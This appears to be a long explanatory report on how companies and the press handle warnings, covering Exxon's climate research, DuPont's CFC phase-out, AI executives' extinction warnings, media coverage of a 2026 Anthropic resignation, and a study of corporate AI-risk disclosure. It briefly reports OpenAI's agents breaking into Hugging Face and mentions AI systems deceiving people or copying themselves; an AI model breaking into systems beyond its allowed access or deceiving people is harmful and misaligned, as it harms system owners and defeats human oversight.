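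In calculating the figure for internal documents, the researchers excused any doubt that warming was real up to 1990, and any doubt that people were causing it up to 1995, because scientists in 1980 had good reason to be unsure. Without that allowance, only 17 per cent of the internal documents simply acknowledged human-caused warming, and 61 per cent combined acknowledgement with doubt. In private, Exxon's staff thought dangerous warming likely but not certain, and said what they were unsure of. The advertorials mostly gave only the doubts, long after those doubts had weakened.

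ExxonMobil has disputed the study's method. Its vice-president for research, Vijay Swarup, objected that the study used Mobil's advertisements to show that Exxon contradicted itself, although the two were separate companies until 1999. He also complained that the researchers examined less than 3 per cent of the advertorials and took them from a collection compiled by the environmental group Greenpeace, as InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reported.

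The objection about Mobil is more serious because most of the internal papers came from Exxon. Supran and Oreskes' *Reply to Comment* (2020) cites a 1983 Mobil status report that put the likely warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.7 to 3.3°C and noted that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. One report is much weaker evidence than Exxon's archive, but it shows that Mobil had heard the warning before it ran the advertisements. The merged company also ran its own advertorials expressing doubt in 2000, and Raymond had spoken only for Exxon in Beijing.

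The complaint about selection was fair, and Supran and Oreskes responded by searching again. In an addendum, they screened 1,448 advertisements and found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause of warming. Of these, 72 per cent expressed doubt. They wrote that this reinforced their original finding, though the share had fallen from 81 per cent. The contrast with the internal papers is still very large.

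Swarup also cited a critical review by the academic Kimberly Neuendorf without mentioning that ExxonMobil had paid for it. The payment doesn't make her criticisms wrong, and the Rockefeller Family Fund had helped pay for the 2017 study. ExxonMobil has accused its critics and their funders of conspiring against it.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 16 temperature projections in Exxon documents from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academics. The study compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. On average, the projected warming was 0.20°C a decade, about the same as independent scientists had predicted. According to the summary, 63 to 83 per cent of the projections were accurate. The lower figure is the share of projections that matched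 the observed rate of warming (10 of 16). The higher figure is the share of separate graphs and tables that matched (10 of 12), since some projections came from the same graph.

Black's 1977 forecast, which he had taken from outside scientists, was the least accurate of the set. It predicted so much warming that a forecast of no warming would have been more accurate. The first warning Exxon's leaders heard correctly predicted warming but overstated the amount, and the company's own research later corrected it. Nobody at Exxon could have known in 1985 how accurate the newer projections would be. But executives who said publicly that models were too unreliable to act on were dismissing work that their own scientists took seriously.

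### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), also spent years disputing a warning about them, but it eventually stopped making them. Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, make foam and propel the contents of spray cans. They don't catch fire or poison people, and hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks them down.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal Nature that this stability was the problem. CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Each atom would then attack ozone, the gas that shields the earth from most of that light:

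Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. When the paper came out, nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

DuPont disputed the theory but told Congress in 1974, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone. This was a bolder commitment than most companies make, but DuPont didn't say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

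Other companies acted sooner where replacing CFCs was cheap. In June 1975 S. C. Johnson, which made household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its American products. It already had other propellants that worked. Many consumers also gave up sprays, and the United States banned most use of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foam. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s and found some promising chemicals, but they would have cost several times as much as CFCs. It largely dropped the search in the early 1980s, when new regulation began to look unlikely.

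In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. DuPont resumed its research on substitutes and in 1986 publicly supported an international limit on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed governments to halving production by the end of the century.

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three senators to keep the company's earlier promise, because he thought the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later, a large scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that natural causes couldn't fully explain it. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had taken part in the panel's work. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production as substitutes became available.

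New evidence explains the date of DuPont's announcement better than the treaty or the state of the substitutes, because neither of those changed in the 20 days between Heckert's letter and it. DuPont also had its own scientist to vouch for the findings, so its managers didn't have to take the word of critics.

Commercial conditions, as well as the evidence, made it possible for DuPont to act so quickly. The treaty was already set to eliminate half the CFC market, and it bound DuPont's competitors too, so a company that left early would lose less to rivals. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue.

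A more cynical explanation is that DuPont wanted to force customers to buy its expensive substitutes. That probably helps explain why it supported a worldwide limit in 1986, since few customers would have paid several times the price without one. It explains DuPont's March 1988 announcement less well, because the company still had to build most of the plants and foreign competitors were developing their own substitutes.

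Regulation and the prospect of substitutes most likely made it affordable for DuPont to stop making CFCs, and the panel's report then persuaded managers to do so. DuPont had refused to stop in 1974, when the case against CFCs was only a theory and there was no treaty or good substitute.

Exxon faced a much harder choice. It could study carbon dioxide for a few million dollars, but acting on the results would have meant selling less of its main product, and it didn't know how to make a replacement at a similar profit. This doesn't excuse the advertisements, since Exxon could have stayed in the oil business without misleading people about the science. But it suggests that the two companies acted differently more because of their finances than because of their executives' character.

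### AI executives who repeat the warning

The heads of several AI companies have responded to warnings by repeating them, which Velsicol and Exxon did not do. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Dario Amodei signed the pacing statement of July 2026.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, regards AI companies' talk of existential risk as a business strategy. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts it with that of the tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking by calling for more research. AI companies, he argues, do the reverse and draw attention to dangers that haven't happened yet. In early 2023, European politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the AI Act then under negotiation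 threatened the companies' profits. In his account, talk of the end of civilisation made those problems look small and suggested that only the people who built the systems could control them.

Others have made related charges. A commentary on the website Flux argued that calling attention to a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with the harm that AI does now. The warnings may also serve as advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. And a large company may hope for rules that require licences and safety tests, because it can spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales while a small competitor can't.

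Kayser-Bril relies mostly on timing, and the details don't fit his argument very well. He cites the 2023 pause letter, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign it. The AI Act that passed in 2024 kept the original proposal's rules on uses such as hiring and added duties for the most capable models, so concern about catastrophe seems to have added to the law. The European Commission later proposed delaying and loosening parts of it, but mainly because it feared that European companies were falling behind.

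Executives have been accused of seeking favourable rules, and the remedies they propose do tend to suit their companies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described proposals that several of them published in July 2026. Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese companies build open ones. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to almost everybody, praised models that anyone can download and run. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that spreading "personal superintelligence" widely would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release.

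A proposal isn't bad just because the company backing it would benefit. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, but the limits were still needed. Legislators can also write rules that don't protect large companies from smaller competitors. California's SB 53, for example, puts little burden on start-ups.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The charge that extinction warnings serve AI companies depends partly on the idea that people can worry about only so much. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report a similar complaint from researchers who study discrimination and other present harms. These researchers feel that talk of extinction has captured regulators and funders and even helps the companies doing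 the harm to recruit staff. Researchers concerned about extinction dispute that funding is so unevenly divided. Bristow and colleagues point out that the two groups support many of the same policies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. In the first two experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter. In the third, they rated all three.

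The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop would support the distraction theory, but it narrowly missed being statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People consistently thought present harms more likely than extinction, whatever they had just read.

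Hoes doesn't seem to have been hoping for this result. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, she announced it by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom". But the experiments address only part of the complaint, because they measured people's opinions minutes after they had read a few headlines, while the critics are mainly worried about legislators, journalists and foundations. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on parliamentary committees, where the number of hearings each year is fixed and an hour on extinction may well replace an hour on hiring software.

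Extinction warnings may also not work well as publicity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the warnings had not produced lasting public action, and that people worried more about AI when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. This could count in the companies' favour, since a company trying to excite the public would have chosen a poor message, or against them, since the same message would suit a company that wanted to look responsible without provoking a protest movement. The paper appeared ten months before Jacob Coxon's posts reached a far larger audience, so it could not take their effect into account.

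### Telling sincerity from publicity

Private papers are the best evidence of what executives believe. If their warnings were only publicity, executives should sound calmer in internal messages than in public, the reverse of what Supran and Oreskes found at Exxon. The little evidence available doesn't show this. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before he had an AI company to promote, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he took the danger for granted in his emails to Elon Musk that year. Coxon also described executives who were more frightened in private. But lawyers chose which of the emails to release, and no outsider has seen a complete set of papers from any leading AI company.

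Another way to judge an executive's position is to see whether it holds when it would constrain the executive's own company. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. His support for rules weakened as they came closer to binding his own company, though he had not announced that the danger was smaller. He may have sincerely changed his mind about regulation. By the summer of 2026 he was again asking the government to prepare ways of slowing AI down.

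Anthropic's record on state law is somewhat better. In 2024 it wrote that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which now applies to it. Supporting a law that binds Anthropic itself is better evidence of sincerity than calling for limits on Chinese access to chips, which mainly bind its competitors.

A researcher could also study the timing of the warnings. Warnings made mainly for publicity should cluster around product launches and fundraising and fade when customers or investors become alarmed, while sincere warnings should continue even when they put a sale or share offering at risk. This would be much easier to check than executives' emails, because nearly all the speeches, launch dates and funding rounds are public.

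Most executives probably have mixed motives, which these tests can't fully separate. An executive can fear a technology, enjoy the attention that fear brings, and sincerely believe that the rules that favour the company are also the safest. Roger Cohen argued for honesty at Exxon in 1982 but later published views that contradicted the scientific mainstream. Outsiders would have been right to call him sincere in 1982, but they would have had little basis for predicting his later position.

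## How does the press treat a warning?

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the New York Times, asked Norbert Wiener for an essay on the "ultimate machine age". Wiener wrote that the new machines could make routine factory workers not worth hiring "at any price". He expected "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" in an economy that valued people only for their labour. He also warned that machines would do what people asked of them "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

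Markel wanted changes to *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949). According to Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*, the Times asked for two rewrites, and MIT's archives hold a third version, eight pages long. In August, the month Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the Times asked him to resend an earlier draft so that its editors could combine it with a later one. Wiener was travelling in Mexico and the draft was in his office, so he gave up. The Times printed a long extract in May 2013, after a researcher found the essay among Wiener's papers.

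Nobody seems to have suppressed the essay. Markel had asked for it, and *Cybernetics* had made Wiener well known. But no recent event had made the subject urgent, so an editor lost little by waiting for a better draft. By 2013 the essay was interesting because much of it had come true.

### What makes a warning news

Journalists look for a familiar person, a conflict or a recent event. A warning about a technology often has none of these, because the harm hasn't happened yet and the argument may be years old. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had two of the three.

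Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) called him "a guy no one's ever heard of", and Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had given much the same warning. But he was accusing his own employers, and a senior colleague agreed with part of the accusation within hours. His resignation was also news, and it came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought the break-in had given people a tangible example of AI going wrong.

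Once the story was running, it gained more of what journalists look for, including conflict and a famous name. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* presented the story as a dispute between scientists and a defence official, who dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Reporters at Gizmodo were "gobsmacked" that "not-at-all breaking news" had caused such a reaction.

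The coverage is much easier to explain afterwards than it would have been to predict. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic that February was also a fresh event with an alarming letter, but it had much less effect. Sharma had praised the company, so reporters had less conflict to write about.

### One resignation, several stories

Within two days of each other, three outlets framed Coxon's warning very differently, with a different problem, cause and remedy in each story.

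Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) placed his posts beside those of Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, and added that the three were "hardly alone". A reader could easily take this as confirmation of the danger from the people best placed to know, and not just as evidence that AI developers believe in it.

In the Scientific American article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed people who defend computer networks. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. An advantage of this view is that it rests on events that had already happened. But Dinaburg would not predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than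 his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring. She thought that thousands of AI agents working together would eventually find a way into a system. Both work for companies that sell security services, and people tend to recognise the kind of problem they know how to solve.

Forlini's main criticism in Fortune was that Coxon's warning was vague. She wanted emails, screenshots and the names of projects that somebody could shut down. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini was gentler, and thought he might make it easier for other researchers to speak. Her complaint about the missing evidence is fair, but the next person to resign would risk a lawsuit by publishing a company's emails.

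| Story | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | AI might kill everyone, and its builders think so | Companies are building systems that nobody knows how to align | A plan for alignment, which Hubinger said Anthropic lacked |
| Hall | AI agents break into real computer systems | Weak safeguards, and networks designed to keep out human attackers | Better security and tighter oversight |
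| Forlini | The public is frightened and has nothing to act on | A warning without documents or examples | More specific disclosures |

Other writers focused on Coxon or his industry. The Daily Wire attacked his credentials and complained that the Wall Street Journal had waited until the tenth paragraph to mention how new he was to Anthropic. Readers should have learned that sooner, though he had also worked at OpenAI. In Prospect, Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) blamed reporters for repeating it.

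Journalists disagreed about whether Coxon was a whistleblower. Axios called him one in a headline, but Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, quoted by Forlini, objected that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he had revealed nothing about their practices. Krietzberg's objection seems right.

Small changes in wording can also alter a warning. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worried that people repeating Coxon's statement would drop the word "could" and turn a possibility into a date. The headlines in Axios and Fortune kept "could". But Coxon had written that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Fortune's headline presented this as his own claim about what AI could do by 2030. Reporters can check what AI developers believe by asking them, but nobody can yet check the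 claim about 2030. MPR News ran an Associated Press story under a calmer headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), which did not mention extinction.

### How to measure coverage

A handful of stories can show that several frames existed, but not how common each was. A critic who thinks the press is hysterical will find hysterical articles, and one who thinks it complacent will find complacent ones. Forlini's piece was also a commentary, so it differed from a news report partly because of its type. Researchers get round these problems with content analysis, which works like this:

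1. Decide which outlets, dates and search words to use, then draw a random sample of the articles that match. A single agency story can appear in hundreds of newspapers, so the researchers also have to decide whether to count it once or every time.
2. Write categories that cover every article without overlapping, with rules for the difficult cases. For Coxon, the categories could be "confirmed danger", "security problem", "unsupported claim" and "other".
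3. Have two people sort the same articles separately, without discussing them.
4. Calculate how often the two agree, and rewrite the rules if they disagree too much.

The last step needs a correction for luck. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and decide whether each one treats Coxon's warning as credible. They agree on 85. If each coder answers "yes" half the time, they would agree on about 50 articles even if they never read a word, because both would say yes to about 25 and no to about 25. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

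kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want about 0.8 and accept somewhat less for tentative conclusions, so these two coders should probably revisit their coding rules.

The correction matters most when nearly all the articles fall into one category. If both coders had answered "yes" about nine times in ten, they would have agreed on roughly 82 articles by chance, and the same 85 agreements would give a kappa of only about 0.2. A study that reports only "85 per cent agreement" could therefore have fairly good or almost worthless coding. High agreement also doesn't prove that the categories make sense, since two people can apply a bad rule consistently.

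### False balance in climate coverage

Reporters who cover a dispute usually give both sides roughly equal attention. This is fair when the dispute is about values, but when it is about facts and nearly all the experts are on one side, it misleads readers about the evidence. Critics call this false balance. The best-known study of it is about global warming.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, looked for this bias in four leading US newspapers: the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the Washington Post and the New York Times. They found 3,543 news articles from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned "global warming", left out opinion pieces, and took 636 at regular intervals from a random starting point. They sorted the articles by how they covered the cause of the warming and what to do about it. In a trial run, the two coders agreed 93 per cent of the time, but the paper gives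 no figure corrected for chance.

Of the 340 articles that dealt with the cause, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural changes explained everything. Another 35 per cent reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 had emphasised the human contribution. Balanced coverage became dominant in 1990, when a small group of sceptics became regular sources and politicians replaced scientists as the people quoted most.

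Reporters had a practical reason to present both sides, because few had the time or training to check a scientific claim themselves. Companies could take advantage of this. In 1998 someone leaked a plan by oil companies and their allies to recruit and train sympathetic scientists and spend $600,000 on media relations. The planners would judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

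One weakness of the study is that it treated balance as a departure from the science from 1990 onwards, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did not report a "discernible" human influence on the climate until 1995. Some of the balanced articles from the early 1990s may therefore have described the evidence quite well. Supran and Oreskes allowed for this when they studied Exxon's documents.

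The other weakness is that Boykoff and Boykoff also counted balance about remedies as bias. Of the 367 articles about remedies, 78 per cent were balanced between cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or compulsory ones. A critic on the blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem, but objected that the pair had confused what the science says with what people ought to do about it. Scientists can establish that the planet is warming, but they have no special authority over whether a carbon limit should be compulsory, and a reporter should probably give both sides of that argument.

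Coverage of the cause of climate change has improved greatly since then. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Two people coded each article, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha. About 2,660 of the articles dealt with that cause.

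| How the article treated the cause | 1988–2002, four US papers | 2005–2019, 17 papers in five countries |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 6% | 0.1% |
| Mainly or significantly people | 35% | 90% |
| People and nature about equally | 53% | 6% |
| Doubtful that people matter | 6% | 4% |

The two columns are not quite comparable. McAllister and colleagues included letters and opinion pieces, and they counted an article as accurate if it took human-caused warming for granted, for example in a report on a bill to cut emissions. But the change is too large to be explained by these differences alone. The New York Times and the Washington Post were in both studies, and in the later one they treated the causes as about equal in only 7 and 4 per cent of articles respectively. Some conservative papers remained well below the average, including Canada's National Post, where 71 per cent of articles were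 accurate.

The press may have partly shifted from balancing views on the cause of climate change to balancing views on what to do about it. McAllister and colleagues cite a study by Wetts, who found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage in three US newspapers as those calling for it. They also cite research suggesting that opponents now put more effort into arguing against particular policies than into denying the science.

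### What studies of AI coverage have found

The same test doesn't work for warnings of extinction from AI, because it compares coverage with an expert consensus, and AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. Giving both views is therefore reasonable if readers also learn how many experts hold each one and how confident they are. The Fox News columnist admitted that journalists who cover "everything from politics to war" had little idea how serious the threat was. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, the media columnist Linehan (2026) thought the coverage had left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

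Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which dangers of AI the press writes about in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected links to English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They removed minor outlets and lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links, which left them with the text of 42,853. The language model GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of these articles, which came from 27 countries, and sorted the effects into categories.

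Half of those 16,312 articles mentioned a risk to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, and a third mentioned a legal or rights problem. Only 7.2 per cent, or less than 3 per cent of all the articles the researchers had collected, mentioned an existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 per cent of articles compared with 6.8 per cent.

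Two researchers sorted 1,060 of the effects by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. The language model's choices matched theirs less closely, scoring only 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers kept the six categories, including existential risk, in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the cases they had found themselves. The model could still have missed up to three in ten of the existential risk cases, and it may have included some that did not belong. Such errors could explain the gap between left and right, which is small.

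Alarm about AI in the press seems to have grown after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to search for language about danger, and found it in 44.8 per cent of articles after the release, up from 37.7 per cent before. Unexplained references to "AI risks" also became more common. The method is crude, though. It counted words such as "safe" as signs of danger, and in one of the main groups of such expressions, only about half the cases mentioned AI as part of the danger.

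Studies disagree about the tone of AI coverage. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found coverage to be largely positive and focused on economics. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, coded 208 articles from three leading US newspapers in the year before generative AI took off and found a cautious tone. The difference may come from the choice of newspapers, since large papers can afford specialist reporters. *Disappointment or hype* also reports that articles were more positive when only a tool's developers or sellers discussed it. A reporter's choice of sources therefore probably matters as much as the newspaper.

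Some of the drama in press coverage comes from comparisons. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Readers learn from such a comparison how worried to be before they have heard any evidence about AI.

These studies measured how often the press mentions a danger. They did not track whether reporters checked particular warnings, stated the qualifications of the people who gave them, or returned to them later. A study of the press coverage of Coxon could do this with fairly little work, because the articles all appeared within a few weeks and concern the same seven posts.

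### Attention that comes and goes

Press attention depends much more on events than on how serious the danger is. In 1988 climate change became a major story in the United States because James Hansen testified to Congress during a summer of heat and drought, although Exxon's managers had heard much the same forecast 11 years earlier.

Press attention to a warning can fall sharply. McAllister and colleagues sampled the same share of articles throughout their study, and found 316 bearing on the cause of climate change from 2007, 90 from 2012 and 337 from 2019. The fall of more than two-thirds between 2007 and 2012 therefore reflects a real loss of interest, even though the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rose every year. Coverage was least accurate in 2010, after hackers had published climate scientists' emails and a summit in Copenhagen had disappointed its supporters.

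In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and fades. The public discovers the problem with alarm and expects a quick solution, then gradually realises what a solution would cost, grows bored or discouraged, and turns to something else. Downs noted that the laws and agencies created during the alarm often outlast it. This is a reason for someone with a warning to have a specific request ready before press coverage begins.

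In February 2026, seven months before Coxon's posts, *AI out of control* (Kurtz, 2026) described the "shock waves" from a single article by a technology worker who wrote that AI had made his expertise obsolete. AI systems kept improving between that article and Coxon's posts, but most of the alarm came in bursts, each set off by one piece of writing from someone few people had heard of.

### Views and beliefs

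Coxon's first post had more than 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) appeared on 9 September, and 142 million when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) appeared the next day. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls past it, and can count the same person more than once. The count is good evidence that the post reached a great many people, but not that any of them believed it.

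A majority of Americans already took the danger seriously before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Three weeks after the resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

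The 20-point difference between the two figures doesn't measure Coxon's effect, because the questions were different. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so the second question should get more positive answers even if nobody has changed their mind. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* makes a fairer comparison by using the same question each time. It found that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. Coxon appeared on both Fox News and the liberal channel MS NOW, so he reached both groups. But three years of other news could explain the rise among liberals, so these figures can't isolate the effect of one post either.

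*Will AI harm humans*, a CBS News poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not to stop, so their concern about the danger did not mean they supported the temporary ban that Coxon had suggested.

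## How can an outsider tell whether a company has taken a warning seriously?

Outsiders can rarely see whether managers believed a warning, but they can more easily see how the company responded afterwards. A company that acknowledges a risk, makes a promise, changes something or sticks to a change usually leaves a document, a delay or an expense that others can find, though all of these signs can mislead.

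| Stage | Observable sign | Where to look | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged in public | The company names the risk in its own words | Annual reports, policy pages, testimony | Lawyers may list a risk only to protect the company from lawsuits, and a silent company may be working on the problem |
| Answered with a promise | A commitment with a date, a threshold or a named official | Safety frameworks, pledges to governments | The wording may be vague, or the company may judge for itself whether it has complied |
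| Acted on | A delayed product, a cancelled project, new spending | Release dates, safety reports, news stories, incident databases | The company may have had another reason, or the action may have cost it very little |
| Kept to over time | The change survives a rival's launch or a new chief executive | Successive versions of the same policy, studies of compliance | The company may quietly rewrite the commitment and then comply with the new version |

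### What the largest companies acknowledge

The broadest evidence on acknowledgement comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers searched the public documents of 200 large companies for statements that recognised an AI risk, whether or not the company described a response. They included the 100 companies with the highest stock-market value in December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

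Searches of the companies' websites produced almost 14,000 results. A language model sorted these and a human reviewer decided which to keep. The researchers ended up with 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They also emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

A keyword search then picked out about 7,000 passages, and a language model compared each one with a list of 24 AI risks. A human reviewer made the final decision on every company and every risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model and the human coders agreed fairly well on whether a passage acknowledged any risk (kappa 0.64 to 0.88). The human coders agreed less well with one another (0.43 to 0.72), so an acknowledgement is evidently hard to define.

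Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the random sample of smaller companies, the published estimate implies that the number was 65. The top 100 make up a tenth of the largest 1,000 companies, so the estimate for all 1,000 is a weighted average:

0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 65% = 61.7%, or about 62%

Without the weights, the figure would be 48.5 per cent, because half the companies in the study are very large. The researchers examined every company in the top 100, so the statistical uncertainty comes from the random sample. The estimate's 95 per cent range is 54 to 70 per cent.

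The companies mostly named familiar problems. Forty-one of the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, 35 weapons and cyberattacks, 29 fraud, 26 loss of privacy and 25 the devaluation of human creativity. These five risks account for more than half of all acknowledgements. Software, telecommunications and other information companies named an average of about seven risks, while companies in farming, mining, construction and most kinds of manufacturing averaged fewer than one.

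Saeri and colleagues compared these results with an earlier survey in which 272 experts on AI risk had rated the same list over several rounds. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts thought more severe (the correlation was −0.16, indistinguishable from zero). None of the top 100 companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in a few hands or that competition could lead developers to neglect safety. Only four acknowledged that AI might acquire dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or spreading copies of itself.

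Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts rated their industry as more vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point scale. Even so, companies in industries rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk did not mention it 77 per cent of the time. Companies that the experts held most responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. For example, 11 of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

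The method probably makes the last comparison look more damning than it should. The researchers left out model cards, the documents in which developers report tests of individual models, and a developer is more likely to discuss misalignment there than in an annual report. They also chose companies by stock-market value, which excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because none was listed on an exchange. The study therefore offers little evidence about the companies that have received most of the recent warnings about AI. The researchers collected nearly all the documents by February 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the resignations that autumn.

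Companies may also be silent about a risk for reasons other than ignorance. A mining company that uses AI to schedule its lorries has little reason to discuss misalignment. Few companies would volunteer that they hold too much power or are rushing out unsafe products, so the zeros for those two risks are not very surprising. A company can also know more than it publishes, as Exxon did about climate change. The study measures what companies are willing to say, and it is a good baseline for seeing whether that changes.

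The researchers also found that 71 of the top 100 companies described at least one precaution. Only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three described a precaution without acknowledging a risk. Companies rarely linked a precaution to a particular risk, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether the precaution is adequate.

### Promises that somebody can check

In September 2026 OpenAI promised to "advocate for compatible international approaches" to several problems, including how to decide when AI development should slow or stop. The promise may be sincere, but nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it. A useful promise is specific enough for an outsider to check later whether the company kept it.

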